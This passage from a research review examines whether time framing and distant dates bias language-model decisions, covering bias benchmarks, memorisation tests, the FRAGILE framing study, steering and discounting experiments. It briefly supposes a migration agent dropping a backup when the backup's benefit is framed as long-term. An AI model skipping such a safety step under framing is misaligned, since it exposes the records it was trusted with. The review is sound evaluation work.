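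A model can also give realistic answers and still get the effect of an intervention wrong. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three small commercial models simulate 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment on 11 climate interventions. The simulated answers were about as accurate as those from simple regressions, but the models' errors in estimating the interventions' effects were twice as large, at around 9 percentage points compared with 4.4. The models also overstated the link between attitudes and actions. The correlation between believing in climate change and acting on it was 0.11 in people and 0.39 in one model's answers. If the same happens with timing, a simulated person who likes a distant plan more will be too likely to choose it.

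### Tests of many biases at once

Other researchers use sets of questions designed to reveal known human biases. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) wrote pairs of prompts for 30 biases that matter in management and filled them in with details from 200 business scenarios. The prompts in a pair usually differed by one deliberate change. To test anchoring, for example, one prompt asked what share of a budget to spend, and the other first asked whether the share should be more than 87%. In 30,000 tests, each of the 30 biases appeared in at least some of the 20 models. The same design could test the effect of start dates by changing "tomorrow" to "next year".

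*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2025) separated questions about preferences, such as how much risk to accept, from questions about beliefs, such as how likely something is. As models improved, their answers to preference questions became more like people's, but their answers to belief questions became more accurate. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of six preference questions, compared with one of six for the older Claude 2. Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten belief questions right, while Gemini 1.0 Pro got two.

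If the pattern that Bini and colleagues found extends to current models, a distant date is more likely to distort how heavily an agent weighs a risk than how it estimates that risk. Asking the agent for its estimate would then not reveal the problem. The evidence is thin because it comes from a few questions and from models released in 2024 or earlier.

### Has the model read the experiment?

Language models learn from text that includes psychology papers, textbooks and many articles about famous experiments. When a model reproduces a published effect, it may have a similar tendency, or it may be repeating what it has learned about the result. Researchers rarely check which explanation is right. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 53 studies that compared models with people, and only one of those studies tested the models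 on new scenarios.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, designed a test to distinguish between the two explanations. Each experiment had a textbook version and a version with the same structure but invented content. Half of the prompts named the experiment, and the other half presented it as a routine task. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, for instance, people judge the length of a line after several others have given the same wrong answer, and about a third go along with the group. In the invented version, the model matched strings of symbols instead of lines.

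The table shows results for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Conformity is how often the model goes along with a group that is wrong. Anchoring runs from 0 (the model ignores an irrelevant number) to 1 (it adopts the number as its estimate). Framing is how much more often the model picks a safe option when the prompt describes outcomes as gains instead of losses. Sunk cost is how much more often it continues a failing project after money has gone into it.

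| Effect | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | Invented, unnamed | Invented, named | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0% | 83% | 0% | 39% | about 37% |
| Framing | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.79 | about 0.50 |
| Anchoring | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.01 | about 0.49 |
| Sunk cost | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | about 0.35 |

Conformity and framing effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. In the conforming answers, the model stated the correct length and then went along with the group, which looks more like role-play than persuasion. Two Llama models ignored the group whether or not the prompt named the experiment. But when the prompt named it and also told the larger Llama model to value group harmony, the model conformed 46% of the time when the task used lines and only 4% when it used symbols. We would expect such a drop if the model had learned about Asch's lines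 in particular.

Memorization alone doesn't explain the other results. Framing was stronger with invented content, so the model can't just have been repeating a figure from a textbook, although it may have learned in general what framing experiments are supposed to show. Anchoring depended on whether the model had already learned the answer. With an invented quantity, the anchor was the only number available, so using it may have been reasonable. The model showed almost no sunk cost bias under any condition, even though that bias is among the best known, so training on descriptions of an effect is evidently not enough to produce it.

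Bose tested every effect except conformity on only one model, with a single scenario for each version. Naming the experiment in the prompt may also work as an instruction, since the word "conformity" is close to a request to conform. Giving a prompt the wrong name would help to rule this out, but Bose has not yet tried it. The prompts that don't name the experiment are more relevant to agents, because a company asking an agent to move its records would not mention a study of temporal distance.

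### Construal-level theory as a test case

Construal-level theory could help show whether a model is repeating published findings or reflecting how people actually answer, because the published effect of distance on abstraction is much larger than the replicated one. A model that repeated the classic papers should choose far more abstract descriptions for next year than for tomorrow, while a model that had only picked up how people answer should show almost no difference.

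One objection is that models generally exaggerate effects. The typical inflation that Cui and colleagues found would turn 0.08 into 0.16 to 0.24, still far from 0.92, but low randomness can inflate an effect much more. Raw scores avoid this problem. With the variation found in people, the original effect corresponds to nearly four extra abstract descriptions out of 19 and the replicated one to about a third of a description, so an experimenter could easily tell them apart.

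A more serious objection is that models also learn from ordinary writing, where the shift towards abstraction that Bhatia and Walasek found could be stronger than the one in the questionnaire. A large effect in a model would still come from its training text, but not necessarily from psychology papers. This matters because a model that has only learned the results of a famous experiment may not show the effect when it plans a migration, whereas a pattern learned from millions of ordinary sentences about next year could affect any plan.

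A small effect would be ambiguous too. Calderon and colleagues published their failed replication in 2025, so recent models may have been trained on it as well as on the original study. A model might also have learned the original finding without it affecting the model's choices, as with sunk cost.

Researchers can ask a model directly what it remembers. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) describes a check in which a model is given a paper's reference and main claim, but not its data, and must state the effect size. Answers within 0.05 of the published Cohen's *d* count as possible signs of memory. A model that answered 0.92 for Liberman and Trope's experiment would almost certainly have come across it. Even then, the memory might not have influenced its answers to the questionnaire, and a model that gave a wrong number might still have learned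 something from the paper.

### Can models tell which findings are real?

Language models can predict some results that nobody had published when they were trained, which suggests they do more than repeat the literature. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, asked GPT-4 to forecast 24 effects from an unpublished experiment on how people judge colleagues who get angry at work. Its average forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for 119 researchers and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) found that a version of GPT-4o whose training text ended in October 2023 predicted the conclusions of papers from 2024 more accurately than those of papers from any earlier year.

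These results show that models can generalise beyond the studies in their training data, but they are weaker evidence that a model would recognise an exaggerated effect. Lippert and colleagues note that the high correlation came mostly from differences between the six qualities that participants rated, such as warmth and competence. A forecaster could get these right from common sense and still misjudge how large a disputed effect is. A model could also be good at predicting what people will do without showing the same bias when it answers as a participant.

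Saynova and colleagues tested more directly whether language models' answers could predict which studies replicate in humans. They repeated 14 studies, of which nine had held up in large human replications and five had not. They counted a study as predicted to replicate if a model's own answers showed the original effect. Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of "replicable" predictions that were correct with the share of replicable studies that the model identified. Predicting that all 14 studies would replicate would score 0.78. Mistral 7B scored 0.77 at its best reliable setting, and GPT-4o scored 0.67.

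The models seldom reproduced an effect that had failed to replicate in people, but they also missed many that had replicated. Saynova and colleagues counted a study as failed whenever the models' answers varied too little to calculate an effect, which makes the models look better at separating real effects from false ones than they were. The human replications had also been public since 2018, so the models could have learned the outcomes. Cui and colleagues reran far more experiments and found the opposite problem, with most results that were null in people becoming significant in the models.

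There is reason to doubt that models would discount the original construal effect. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas* (2024) reran published findings from media research and found that models reproduced larger effects more often. This is usually sensible because large effects tend to be more robust. The construal effect is an exception because, although it was large (0.92), it came from only 32 people.

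New activities would be a better test than the old questionnaire. An experimenter could write concrete and abstract descriptions of tasks that no psychologist has used, such as restoring a backup ("copying files to a test server" or "protecting customers' records"), without mentioning psychology. If the model chose more abstract descriptions for activities planned for next year, but only among the 19 original ones, it would probably be drawing on the published studies. If it did so for the new activities too, it would have a more general habit, and the experimenter could then check whether the same change of date also affects which plan the model chooses.

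## Experiments that change only the time frame of a choice

*Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the stated timing of consequences changes which option a model chooses. Its benchmark, FRAGILE, contains about 24,000 two-way decisions and reworded versions of each. Three small open models changed 23% to 38% of their answers when the rewording concerned time, but they also changed 16% to 23% after a neutral paraphrase. For two of the three models, the whole difference between these rates comes from medical triage, where words about timing may be evidence of who needs treatment first.

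### How FRAGILE works

The decisions come from existing datasets in four domains. In the moral dilemmas, a model chooses between two contested actions. In the legal domain, it rules for one side in a US Supreme Court case. In medical triage, it decides which patient to treat first when resources are short. In the role conflicts, it weighs competing duties, such as those to an employer and to a family.

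The model first answers each question in its original form ten times, with some randomness, and the majority answer counts as its decision. Another language model then rewrites the two options. In the "temporal slice" version, the option the model rejected gets short-term wording, such as "right now" or "this week", and the option it chose gets long-term wording, such as "in the long run" or "months from now". The rewriter may move the existing consequences nearer or further away but may not add new kinds of consequence. This mainly varies the outcome delay and does not test plans that start later.

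FRAGILE also rewords scenarios in two ways that don't involve time. One emphasizes a particular value, such as security. The other makes an option more vivid by describing it as a scene of physical action.

The main measure is the flip rate, the share of decisions that change:

flip rate = (number of cases where *y*(framed) ≠ *y*(base)) / *N*,

where *y* is the model's decision and *N* is the number of cases. Some flips would happen after any rewording, because a model that is almost evenly split between two options needs very little to change its answer. Hwang and colleagues therefore also translated the texts into another language and back, which changes the words but should keep the meaning. The flip rate for these texts is the paraphrase baseline. Timing has an effect of its own only if it causes more flips than that.

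### Mostly a result about triage

Each cell below shows the flip rate after the temporal rewording, followed by the paraphrase baseline, both in percent. The last row is a simple average of the three domains other than triage.

| Domain | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 11.5 / 15.5 | 9.9 / 13.2 | 26.1 / 13.3 |
| Medical triage | 78.8 / 42.2 | 56.0 / 12.5 | 55.2 / 23.5 |
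| Supreme Court cases | 23.6 / 21.0 | 23.1 / 18.2 | 27.2 / 19.8 |
| Role conflicts | 23.0 / 22.2 | 14.5 / 22.2 | 53.2 / 29.0 |
| Published average | 30.2 / 23.3 | 23.0 / 15.9 | 37.9 / 19.8 |
| Average without triage | 19.4 / 19.6 | 15.8 / 17.9 | 35.5 / 20.7 |

Triage makes up less than 2% of the decisions in FRAGILE but has about a fifth of the weight in the published averages. With triage excluded, timing words changed the answers of Llama and Mistral no more often than a paraphrase did. Qwen's answers, however, also changed much more often in the role conflicts and the moral dilemmas.

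Hwang and colleagues rely partly on a finer measure. They call a flip large if the probabilities of the two answers also moved by at least 0.3, which they equate with a change from 65:35 to 35:65. Timing looks more important by this measure. On average, the temporal rewording caused large flips in 20.0% of cases for Llama (compared with 2.7% for paraphrases), 21.6% for Mistral (11.4%) and 21.7% for Qwen (15.6%). Another table in the same paper gives 10.5% for Llama. Triage again contributes a lot. Paraphrases caused more large flips than timing words in four of the twelve combinations of model and domain, none of them in triage.

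Their significance tests add little evidence because they test whether the average change in probabilities is greater than zero. The change is measured as a distance, which can't be negative, so random variation alone would produce a significant result. Vivid wording also produced one, although on average it caused no more flips than a paraphrase.

In the appendix, three other small open models changed 24% to 32% of their answers after the temporal rewording. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini changed 18.8%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite changed 31.5%. Triage again stood out, with all five models changing more than 60% of their answers. On the other datasets, GPT-4o-mini changed 3% to 15%. The tables for these models have no paraphrase baseline, so much of the change could be ordinary instability. Across six model families, Hwang and colleagues report that changing the timing altered answers an average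 of 8.6 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. The excess was 21.3 points for value-laden retelling and about zero for vividness.

They also report a flip rate of 87.2% for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, but this figure is hard to trust. The four categories in that table should add up to 100%, but they add up to 136% for the temporal rewording. Vivid wording has a flip rate of 86.4% in the same table, although it hardly affected the other models.

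### Only one direction

Hwang and colleagues always put the short-term wording on the option that the model had rejected, so the flips can reveal only a pull towards the nearer outcome. Let *m* be the model's original preference for its chosen option, *s* the pull of short-term over long-term wording, and *e* the random effect of any rewording. The decision flips when

*s* + *e* > *m*.

If *s* is positive, the model will flip more often than in the paraphrase baseline. If *s* is negative, meaning that long-term wording makes the model more likely to choose an option, it will flip less often and look unusually stable. This could explain why Llama and Mistral changed fewer answers in the moral dilemmas after the temporal rewording than after a paraphrase, though the difference could also be due to chance. Putting the short-term wording on the chosen option instead would help to distinguish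 these explanations. The condition for a flip would then be −*s* + *e* > *m*, so a model with negative *s* would flip more often than in the baseline.

Suppose a model decides to back up the customer records before migrating them. Following FRAGILE's procedure, an experimenter would then write that the backup protects the records in the long run, while skipping it saves three hours right now. If the model dropped the backup, that would suggest it favours near benefits. But the procedure never produces the opposite pair, in which the backup protects the records tonight and the benefits of the quicker migration come over the following months. It therefore can't show whether making a safety constraint's benefit more immediate would strengthen the constraint.

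The rewording also shifts the timing of benefits and harms together. If an option would win public trust but anger donors, its short-term version brings both consequences closer. A model that gave extra weight to everything near should also give more weight to the donors' anger. A model that favoured options containing words like "immediately" would do so regardless of whether their consequences were good or bad. Testing options with only good or only bad consequences would separate these two explanations.

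### When a date is part of the facts

Hwang and colleagues say their rewordings preserve the facts, but this is questionable when the rewording changes the time frame. In one of their examples, a politician can direct funds to "the immediate needs of the community", such as food and shelter. The long-term version refers instead to "enduring needs" and to rebuilding infrastructure "over time". Feeding people who are hungry this week is a different policy from supporting them for years, and someone could reasonably favour one and oppose the other.

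The quality checks would not catch this, because the language model that scored each rewording was told to treat changes in how near a consequence is as framing and to penalise only invented or missing facts. The temporal rewordings averaged 4.9 out of 5 for keeping the facts, and the example about the community's needs received full marks.

"This week" and "months from now" don't describe the same situation, so a model that responds to them differently has not necessarily failed. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026), which examines how models respond to negated questions, makes the general point that different answers don't show a failure if people could legitimately read the two wordings differently. Experiments on gains and losses avoid this problem because "90% survive" and "10% die" describe the same outcome. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), Zhang, Cui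 and colleagues used pairs of this kind in 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal rights. Across seven models, the advice changed category in 32.4% of cases, more often than when the same prompt was run again. Most of these changes were to or from an uncertain answer, and few were outright reversals.

The problem is most serious in triage. A nurse who reads that treatment will help one patient immediately and another over the coming months has good reason to start with the first. In a version with three patients, Hwang and colleagues defined the correct answer as the most urgent patient. Llama changed 83.6% of its answers after the temporal rewording. A word like "immediately" is relevant to which patient is most urgent, even if the rewriter added it without a medical basis.

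The small models also seem to have been poor at the triage task itself. After the temporal rewording, their answers were right about 46% to 50% of the time, roughly what guessing between two patients would give. Llama had changed 42.2% of its triage answers after a paraphrase alone. A model that could tell from the description which patient was sicker might be less affected by an incidental word about timing.

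### Urgency or construal?

Hwang and colleagues used the logit lens to see how timing words affect a decision inside the model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers, *h*, that represents what the model has computed so far. The last step multiplies the final list by a matrix, *W*, to give every word in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens multiplies the lists from earlier layers by the same matrix, *W* · *h*, to show roughly which words score highest at that point.

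Hwang and colleagues compared the decisions that flipped with those that didn't. The two groups looked alike through the early and middle layers and separated only in the last few. With the temporal rewording, the words whose scores rose included "immediate" and "instantly" in Mistral, and "Out" and "OUT" in Llama. Vivid wording raised the scores of a mixture of words such as "tie", "escape" and "silent", with no consistent shift towards either option. Hwang and colleagues conclude that timing words activate an internal signal of urgency, which produces a bias towards the present.

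This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The short-term options contain words like "immediately", so related words could rise in score because they are in the prompt. Reading "OUT" as a sign of outcomes or urgency is speculative. Detecting a signal in a model's internal state also doesn't show that the model uses it to make its decision. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) tested whether a simple classifier could detect an emergency from a model's internal state, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Just after the case description, the classifier scored at least 0.95 for all three models. At the point of decision, it still scored about 0.87 for a 4-billion-parameter model, but only about 0.5 for a Qwen model.

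The comparison with vividness is more relevant to construal-level theory. If near dates affected choices by making an option more concrete, concrete wording without dates should have a similar effect. It had no effect beyond the paraphrase baseline. The average flip rates were 17.4% against 18.5% for Llama, 8.6% against 11.3% for Mistral, and 14.0% against 14.0% for Qwen. This is some evidence against concreteness as the explanation for the flips in triage, which urgency explains better.

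FRAGILE doesn't test the theory's main prediction, that distance shifts weight from feasibility to desirability. Testing that requires a choice between a more desirable option and a more feasible one, with the same date on both. FRAGILE's options have different dates and differ in many other ways. The vivid versions also describe an action more dramatically without distinguishing why someone does it from how, and they leave the other option unchanged instead of making it more abstract. So the results favour urgency over one possible role for concreteness, but the theory remains largely untested.

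### Removing the sensitivity to time

Hwang and colleagues also propose a remedy, VALIGN, which provides some causal evidence. It begins with an instruction to step back from how urgent or vivid a situation sounds and to rely on core values. It then changes the model's internal state at a layer about two-thirds of the way through:

*h*\* = *h* + *αw*

*h*′ = *h*\* − Σ (*h*\* · *v*ᵢ) *v*ᵢ.

Here *w* is a direction that they extract while the model describes its own values, and *α* sets how strongly to push the internal state towards it. When the timing or vividness of the wording changes, the internal state changes most along the four directions *v*ᵢ. The second step removes the part of the state that lies along these four directions.

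VALIGN lowered the temporal flip rate from 30.2% to 13.3% for Llama, from 23.0% to 16.8% for Mistral and from 37.9% to 19.5% for Qwen. Without the removal step, Llama's rate was 45.6%, so the directions it removes seem to influence the model's decisions. But those directions mix timing with vividness, and no evidence links them specifically to urgency.

Much of the benefit did not require access to the model's internals. A system prompt instruction to rely on values lowered the rates to 21.2%, 21.3% and 19.5%, and Qwen's rate was the same as with the full method. But asking for an objective evaluation raised the rates to between 52% and 56%. Two random answers to a question with two options disagree half the time, so that instruction may have made the answers close to random instead of more sensitive to timing.

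Fewer flips also don't guarantee better decisions. On the same reworded questions, triage accuracy was 0.2 to 6.7 percentage points higher with VALIGN than without it. In the role conflicts, accuracy rose by 16.5 points for Qwen and fell by 14.3 for Llama. An agent that ignored all wording about time would miss real deadlines, so a useful remedy would have to remove only the influence of that wording that the facts don't justify.

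### Cleaner changes of date

Other researchers have changed dates or units of time with less risk of changing anything else. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025) describes a test in which models ranked search results by relevance, and the only change was an invented publication date added to each passage. All seven models moved passages with newer dates up the list. The average date in the top half of the list became four to fifteen months more recent, depending on the model and the collection of passages. A date alone can therefore affect a model's judgment, although these were past dates on documents, and newer information is often more useful.

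*Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (Yang, Gudavalli and Hu, 2026) came closer to changing only how a prompt describes time. The study used a card game in which two players must put down numbered cards in ascending order without communicating, so how long a partner waits is the only clue to that partner's cards. Because a text model doesn't experience the wait, each prompt stated how much time had passed and asked whether to play or keep waiting. The stated time advanced in steps of 1, 0.5 or 0.25 seconds.

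The size of the step changed how long the models waited, sometimes substantially, though it shouldn't matter because ten seconds is the same length of time in either case. The models seem to have responded partly to the number of prompts instead of the number of seconds. Larger models were more consistent. A test of agents could have a similar problem if the version with a distant date also had a longer prompt or more steps.

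A model can also recognise what a date implies and still give advice that ignores it. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models a record of an earlier conversation about an appointment, such as a medical check-up, and notes on how to prepare for it. The user then asked how to spend the evening. The prompt was the same each time, and only the date on a clock the model could consult changed.

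In 40 matched pairs where the model checked the clock, it treated the appointment as upcoming in all 40 answers given the day before the appointment and in 17 of the 40 given thirty days after it. Across several versions of the test, the models acknowledged in their written reasoning that the appointment had passed in 342 of 346 cases, but in 116 of those they still told the user in the final answer to prepare for it. The error disappeared when the prompt stated outright that the date had passed. It also varied greatly between models. In the matched pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash made the error in 10 of 11 cases and the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in none of 9.

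A null result is hard to interpret. If an agent wrote the same plan for tomorrow and for next year, the distance in time might not affect its planning, or the agent might have failed to connect the date with the plan. An experimenter could check whether it made that connection by including a detail that should depend on the date, such as whether a software licence will still be valid.

Even when an experiment changes only the date, the new date can give a model a good reason to behave differently. In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026), language model agents traded contracts on future events, with settlement in either four days or two years. With the longer wait, they traded less and their prices were less accurate. Money tied up for two years can't earn a return elsewhere, so trading less may be sensible whatever the agents' construal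 level.

### Telling a model to care about the future

Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, kept the dates and amounts the same and changed the attitude the model was told to take. They instructed it to be "future-oriented" in all its answers in one prompt and "present-oriented" in another. Twelve models chose between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. Each had to report the first of eight questions at which it would switch to the later payment.

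From these answers, Mazyaki and colleagues estimated a discount factor, *δ*, which is how much a later payment is worth as a fraction of an immediate one. Someone who prefers 20 cents in four weeks to 19 cents now has a discount factor of at least 19/20, or 0.95. The effect of the instruction is the difference between the two averages,

*δ*(future-oriented) − *δ*(present-oriented).

The questions allowed for factors between 0.62 and 0.95, so the largest possible difference was 0.33. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini came near that. Most of the others shifted little, and GPT-4o became less patient when prompted to be future-oriented. Some models gave the same answer each time a question was repeated, while GPT-4o's answers varied widely.

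The answer format may explain some of these failures. The models had to reply with only a number, which is difficult for a model that can't work through eight comparisons first. The two that succeeded were reasoning models, which do that work before they answer. GPT-4o may have understood "future-oriented" and still picked the wrong question number.

DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini also became more patient when the prompt told them to act as a finance minister, and less patient when it described a national disaster with scarce resources. No date changed in either case. A plan for a distant year often comes with such cues, like a senior role or a strategic purpose, while a plan for tonight may come with an emergency. An experiment that changed both the cues and the date would not show which had affected the agent.

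## How models discount delayed rewards and delayed harms

The discount factor that Mazyaki and colleagues estimated measures how much weight an outcome loses when it comes later. Economists have long measured this in people by offering them a choice between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later, and since 2023 researchers have given language models similar choices. The first models they tested were much less patient than people, while newer commercial models mostly choose as if they expected ordinary interest rates. Nearly all of these tests concern money, but an agent that approves a harmful plan can also risk other kinds of harm.

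### Two discount curves

An intertemporal choice is a choice between outcomes that arrive at different times. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) explains that such choices are useful as a test because they separate preference from effort, attention and planning. They therefore isolate the effect of outcome delay but reveal little about feasibility, since accepting $1,000 next year is no harder than accepting $500 today.

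Let *A* be the amount, *D* the delay and *V* what the delayed amount is worth now. An exponential discounter takes off the same percentage for every year of delay, like compound interest in reverse:

*V* = *A* / (1 + *r*)ᴰ.

Here *r* is the yearly discount rate and *D* is in years. A hyperbolic discounter takes off a lot for the first stretch of waiting and less for each later one:

*V* = *A* / (1 + *kD*).

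With *D* in days and *k* = 0.013 per day, $1,000 due in a year is worth 1,000 / (1 + 0.013 × 365), or about $174. With *k* = 0.005, it is worth about $354. Someone with the higher rate would therefore take $200 today over $1,000 in a year, while someone with the lower rate would wait.

The two curves can agree at one delay and differ greatly at others. An exponential discounter with a rate of 182.5% a year values $1,000 due in a year at $354, as does a hyperbolic discounter with *k* = 0.005. At 30 days, the hyperbolic value is lower ($870 compared with $918), and at five years it is much higher ($99 compared with $6).

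Only the hyperbolic curve allows a preference to reverse when both dates move by the same amount. With *k* = 0.005, $500 today is better than $1,000 in a year, which is worth $354. If both payments move five years further away, the smaller one is worth $49 and the larger one $84, so waiting for the larger one is better. For an exponential discounter, the move reduces both values by the same factor, so the choice stays the same.

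Malberg and colleagues tested models for hyperbolic discounting by checking whether they chose a smaller reward when it was immediate but a larger, later one when both were far off. At least some of the models showed this reversal. Construal-level theory predicts the same reversal for a different reason: when both rewards are far off, the wait matters less than the size of the payment. Hyperbolic discounting in a model therefore doesn't prove that the model represents distant dates more abstractly.

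### From impatient models to patient ones

Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to answer as survey participants who earn tokens. The models chose between 1,000 tokens in a month and a larger number later. The extra wait ranged from one month to three years, and the interest earned by waiting ranged from 5% to 200% a year. At 200%, waiting three more years would have turned the 1,000 tokens into 27,000.

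GPT-3.5 chose the later payment 22% of the time and GPT-4 16% of the time. GPT-3.5's choices varied with the length of the wait but not with the interest rate, so they fit neither discount curve. GPT-4's choices did vary with the interest rate and implied a yearly discount rate of roughly 170% to 220%. At 200%, a token due in a year is worth a third of a token now. The human studies that Goli and Singh cite all found rates below 100%. When Goli and Singh offered GPT-4 dollars in English, its rate was 119%, compared with 4% to 30% in human studies that used dollars.

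GPT-4 chose the later payment more often when it had to explain its reasoning first, doing so 34.5% of the time. As the wait got longer, its explanations included more discussion of risk and uncertainty and less of what else the tokens could earn, while discussion of urgent needs stayed about the same. Some of its discounting may therefore reflect doubt about whether the later payment would arrive, rather than impatience.

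Goli and Singh ran the test in 22 languages, which gives some evidence on whether the wording of time affects patience. German and Mandarin speakers can describe tomorrow in the present tense, whereas English speakers usually need "will" or "going to". GPT-4 was slightly more patient in languages like German and Mandarin, and some researchers have reported the same pattern in people who speak them. The confidence intervals for its discount rate, 172% to 195% in those languages and 195% to 221% in the others, only just touch. Tense may not explain the difference, because languages differ in many other ways, and the ranking of individual languages changed a lot with the model and the prompt.

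*LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) also found steep discounting, but only three of its nine models passed the checks for inclusion. Models chose between an amount up to $1,000 now and $1,000 after a delay of between one month and 50 years. To be included, a model had to value the payment less as the delay grew and prefer some money to none. All three that passed discounted the future more than people do.

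In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) examined the shape of models' discount curves. They had models choose between $1,000 now and $500 to $30,000 after one to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later amount at which a model would be equally likely to choose either option. If that amount is $2,000 for a one-year delay, the model values a dollar next year at 50 cents now. GPT-4o's values fit a hyperbola closely but an exponential curve poorly. In larger models, the hyperbolic fit was better and the exponential fit was worse.

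Mazeika and colleagues infer that the larger models give considerable weight to the future. The hyperbolic shape of the discount curve alone doesn't support that, because a hyperbola falls steeply before it flattens. With *k* = 0.013, a payment five years away keeps 4% of its value, compared with 78% under exponential discounting at 5% a year. The hyperbolic value exceeds the exponential one only after about 130 years, and the experiment tested delays of up to five years.

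*Artificial Finance* (2025) compared seven models with people in 53 countries on the discount factor, *δ*, and on present bias, measured by *β*, an extra reduction in the value of anything that isn't immediate. The models were near the patient end on both. Four of them, including GPT-4.1, had a *δ* above 1, which means that waiting adds value. Taken literally, they would sometimes turn down $100 now for less than $100 later. *Artificial Finance* interprets this as a sign that the models' answers may not come from coherent reasoning, so their apparent patience is hard to interpret.

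### Claude 3.5 and 4.5 Sonnet

In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) tested 16 commercial models released between May 2024 and November 2025. Each model chose on behalf of a user between $100 now and a larger sum in a month, six months, a year or five years, and explained its choice. Fish and colleagues asked each question 20 times, reversing the order of the options in half of the runs. They then looked for the yearly interest rate that best matched all of a model's choices.

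That rate was 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 6.8% for the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The newer model's choices also fitted a single rate better, with a reliability score of 0.91 versus 0.80, where 1 is a perfect fit. In a separate test, the prompt specified the user's interest rate, and both models applied it almost without error (0.97 and 0.99). Arithmetic errors alone therefore don't explain the older model's higher rate.

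The other models had discount rates between 3.8% (GPT-5 mini) and 11.3% (Gemini 3 Pro Preview). Newer models tended to be more consistent but were not always more patient. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had about twice the rate of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it was also partly an exception on consistency, because it was more impatient when the alternative was a month away. Fish and colleagues suggest that it may have allowed for the trouble of waiting for a later payment, which would matter more when the gain is only a few dollars.

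They also added a user's name to the prompt, trying 36 names on six models. The choice of model explained 97.9% of the variation in the rates, and the name had no significant effect. This result is reassuring, but the test was weak because a name should have hardly any bearing on the answer. Changing the role or the range of offers could matter much more.

### Models without an orderly pattern

A discounter of either kind needs more compensation for a longer wait. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found that most of the open models they tested, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, did not follow even this rule. The models chose between a smaller sum, usually today, and a larger one up to 180 days later. No sum was above $85. The researchers fitted the probability of choosing the later payment as

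*P*(later) = *σ*(*b*₀ + *b*₁*d* + *b*₂*p*),

where *d* is the delay, *p* is how much larger the later payment is in percent, and *σ* is a function that turns any number into a probability. The model is equally likely to choose either option when the sum in brackets is zero, so the premium it needs is

*p* = −(*b*₀ + *b*₁*d*) / *b*₂.

Normally *b*₁ is negative, because delay makes the later payment less attractive, and *b*₂ is positive, because a higher premium makes it more attractive. The required premium then rises with the delay, but for Qwen3-4B it fell. Models generally did not follow the expected pattern. Qwen3-8B was the clearest exception, though it barely discounted over short delays. Letting models reason before answering made them more consistent on other tests of rational choice, but several reasoning models still did not discount in the expected way.

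In the same year, *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* reported discount rates below the human level, the opposite of the early results.

### Why the studies disagree

The table converts the main estimates to a common scale, the present value of $1,000 due in a year. The ranges for GPT-4 cover both groups of languages.

| Source | Model | Task | Value now |
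|---|---|---|---|
| Goli and Singh | GPT-4 | Survey participant, answer only | $312 to $368 |
| Goli and Singh | GPT-4 | Survey participant, with explanation | $405 to $453 |
| Fish and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Choosing for a user, with explanation | about $895 |
| Fish and colleagues | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Choosing for a user, with explanation | about $935 |
| Human studies with dollars, cited by Goli and Singh | – | – | $769 to $962 |

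Newer models may be more patient, but the questions also changed. The role can matter even when the sums stay the same, because a survey participant can have bills to pay this month, while someone advising a stranger doesn't see such needs and is likely to think about interest rates. In the study by Mazyaki and colleagues, the two models that responded clearly to instructions also chose patiently when the prompt only told them to act as an AI assistant.

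Three of the studies tested GPT-4o, and its results depended heavily on the method. Its discounting followed a smooth hyperbola in Mazeika and colleagues' study, and in Fish and colleagues' it chose fairly consistently, with a discount rate of 6.7% a year. Mazyaki and colleagues found its answers so scattered that they compared it to a random number generator. They didn't allow explanations, but that can't be the whole reason, since Mazeika and colleagues also allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. However, each of Mazeika and colleagues' questions required one comparison, instead of the eight in Mazyaki and colleagues' study.

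The range of offers also limits which rates a study can find. Fish and colleagues considered no rate above 20%, so their test could not have measured GPT-4's rate of around 200%. Tak and colleagues' offers were poorly suited to measuring low rates. At 11.4% a year, a model would need a premium of about 5% to wait 180 days, and most of their later payments offered much more than that. A model as patient as those in *EconEvals* should have accepted nearly all of them. Its few refusals would have been mostly noise, and a curve fitted to noise can slope either way. This might explain some of the disorder, but probably not all of it, because Qwen3-8B gave an orderly pattern on the same questions.

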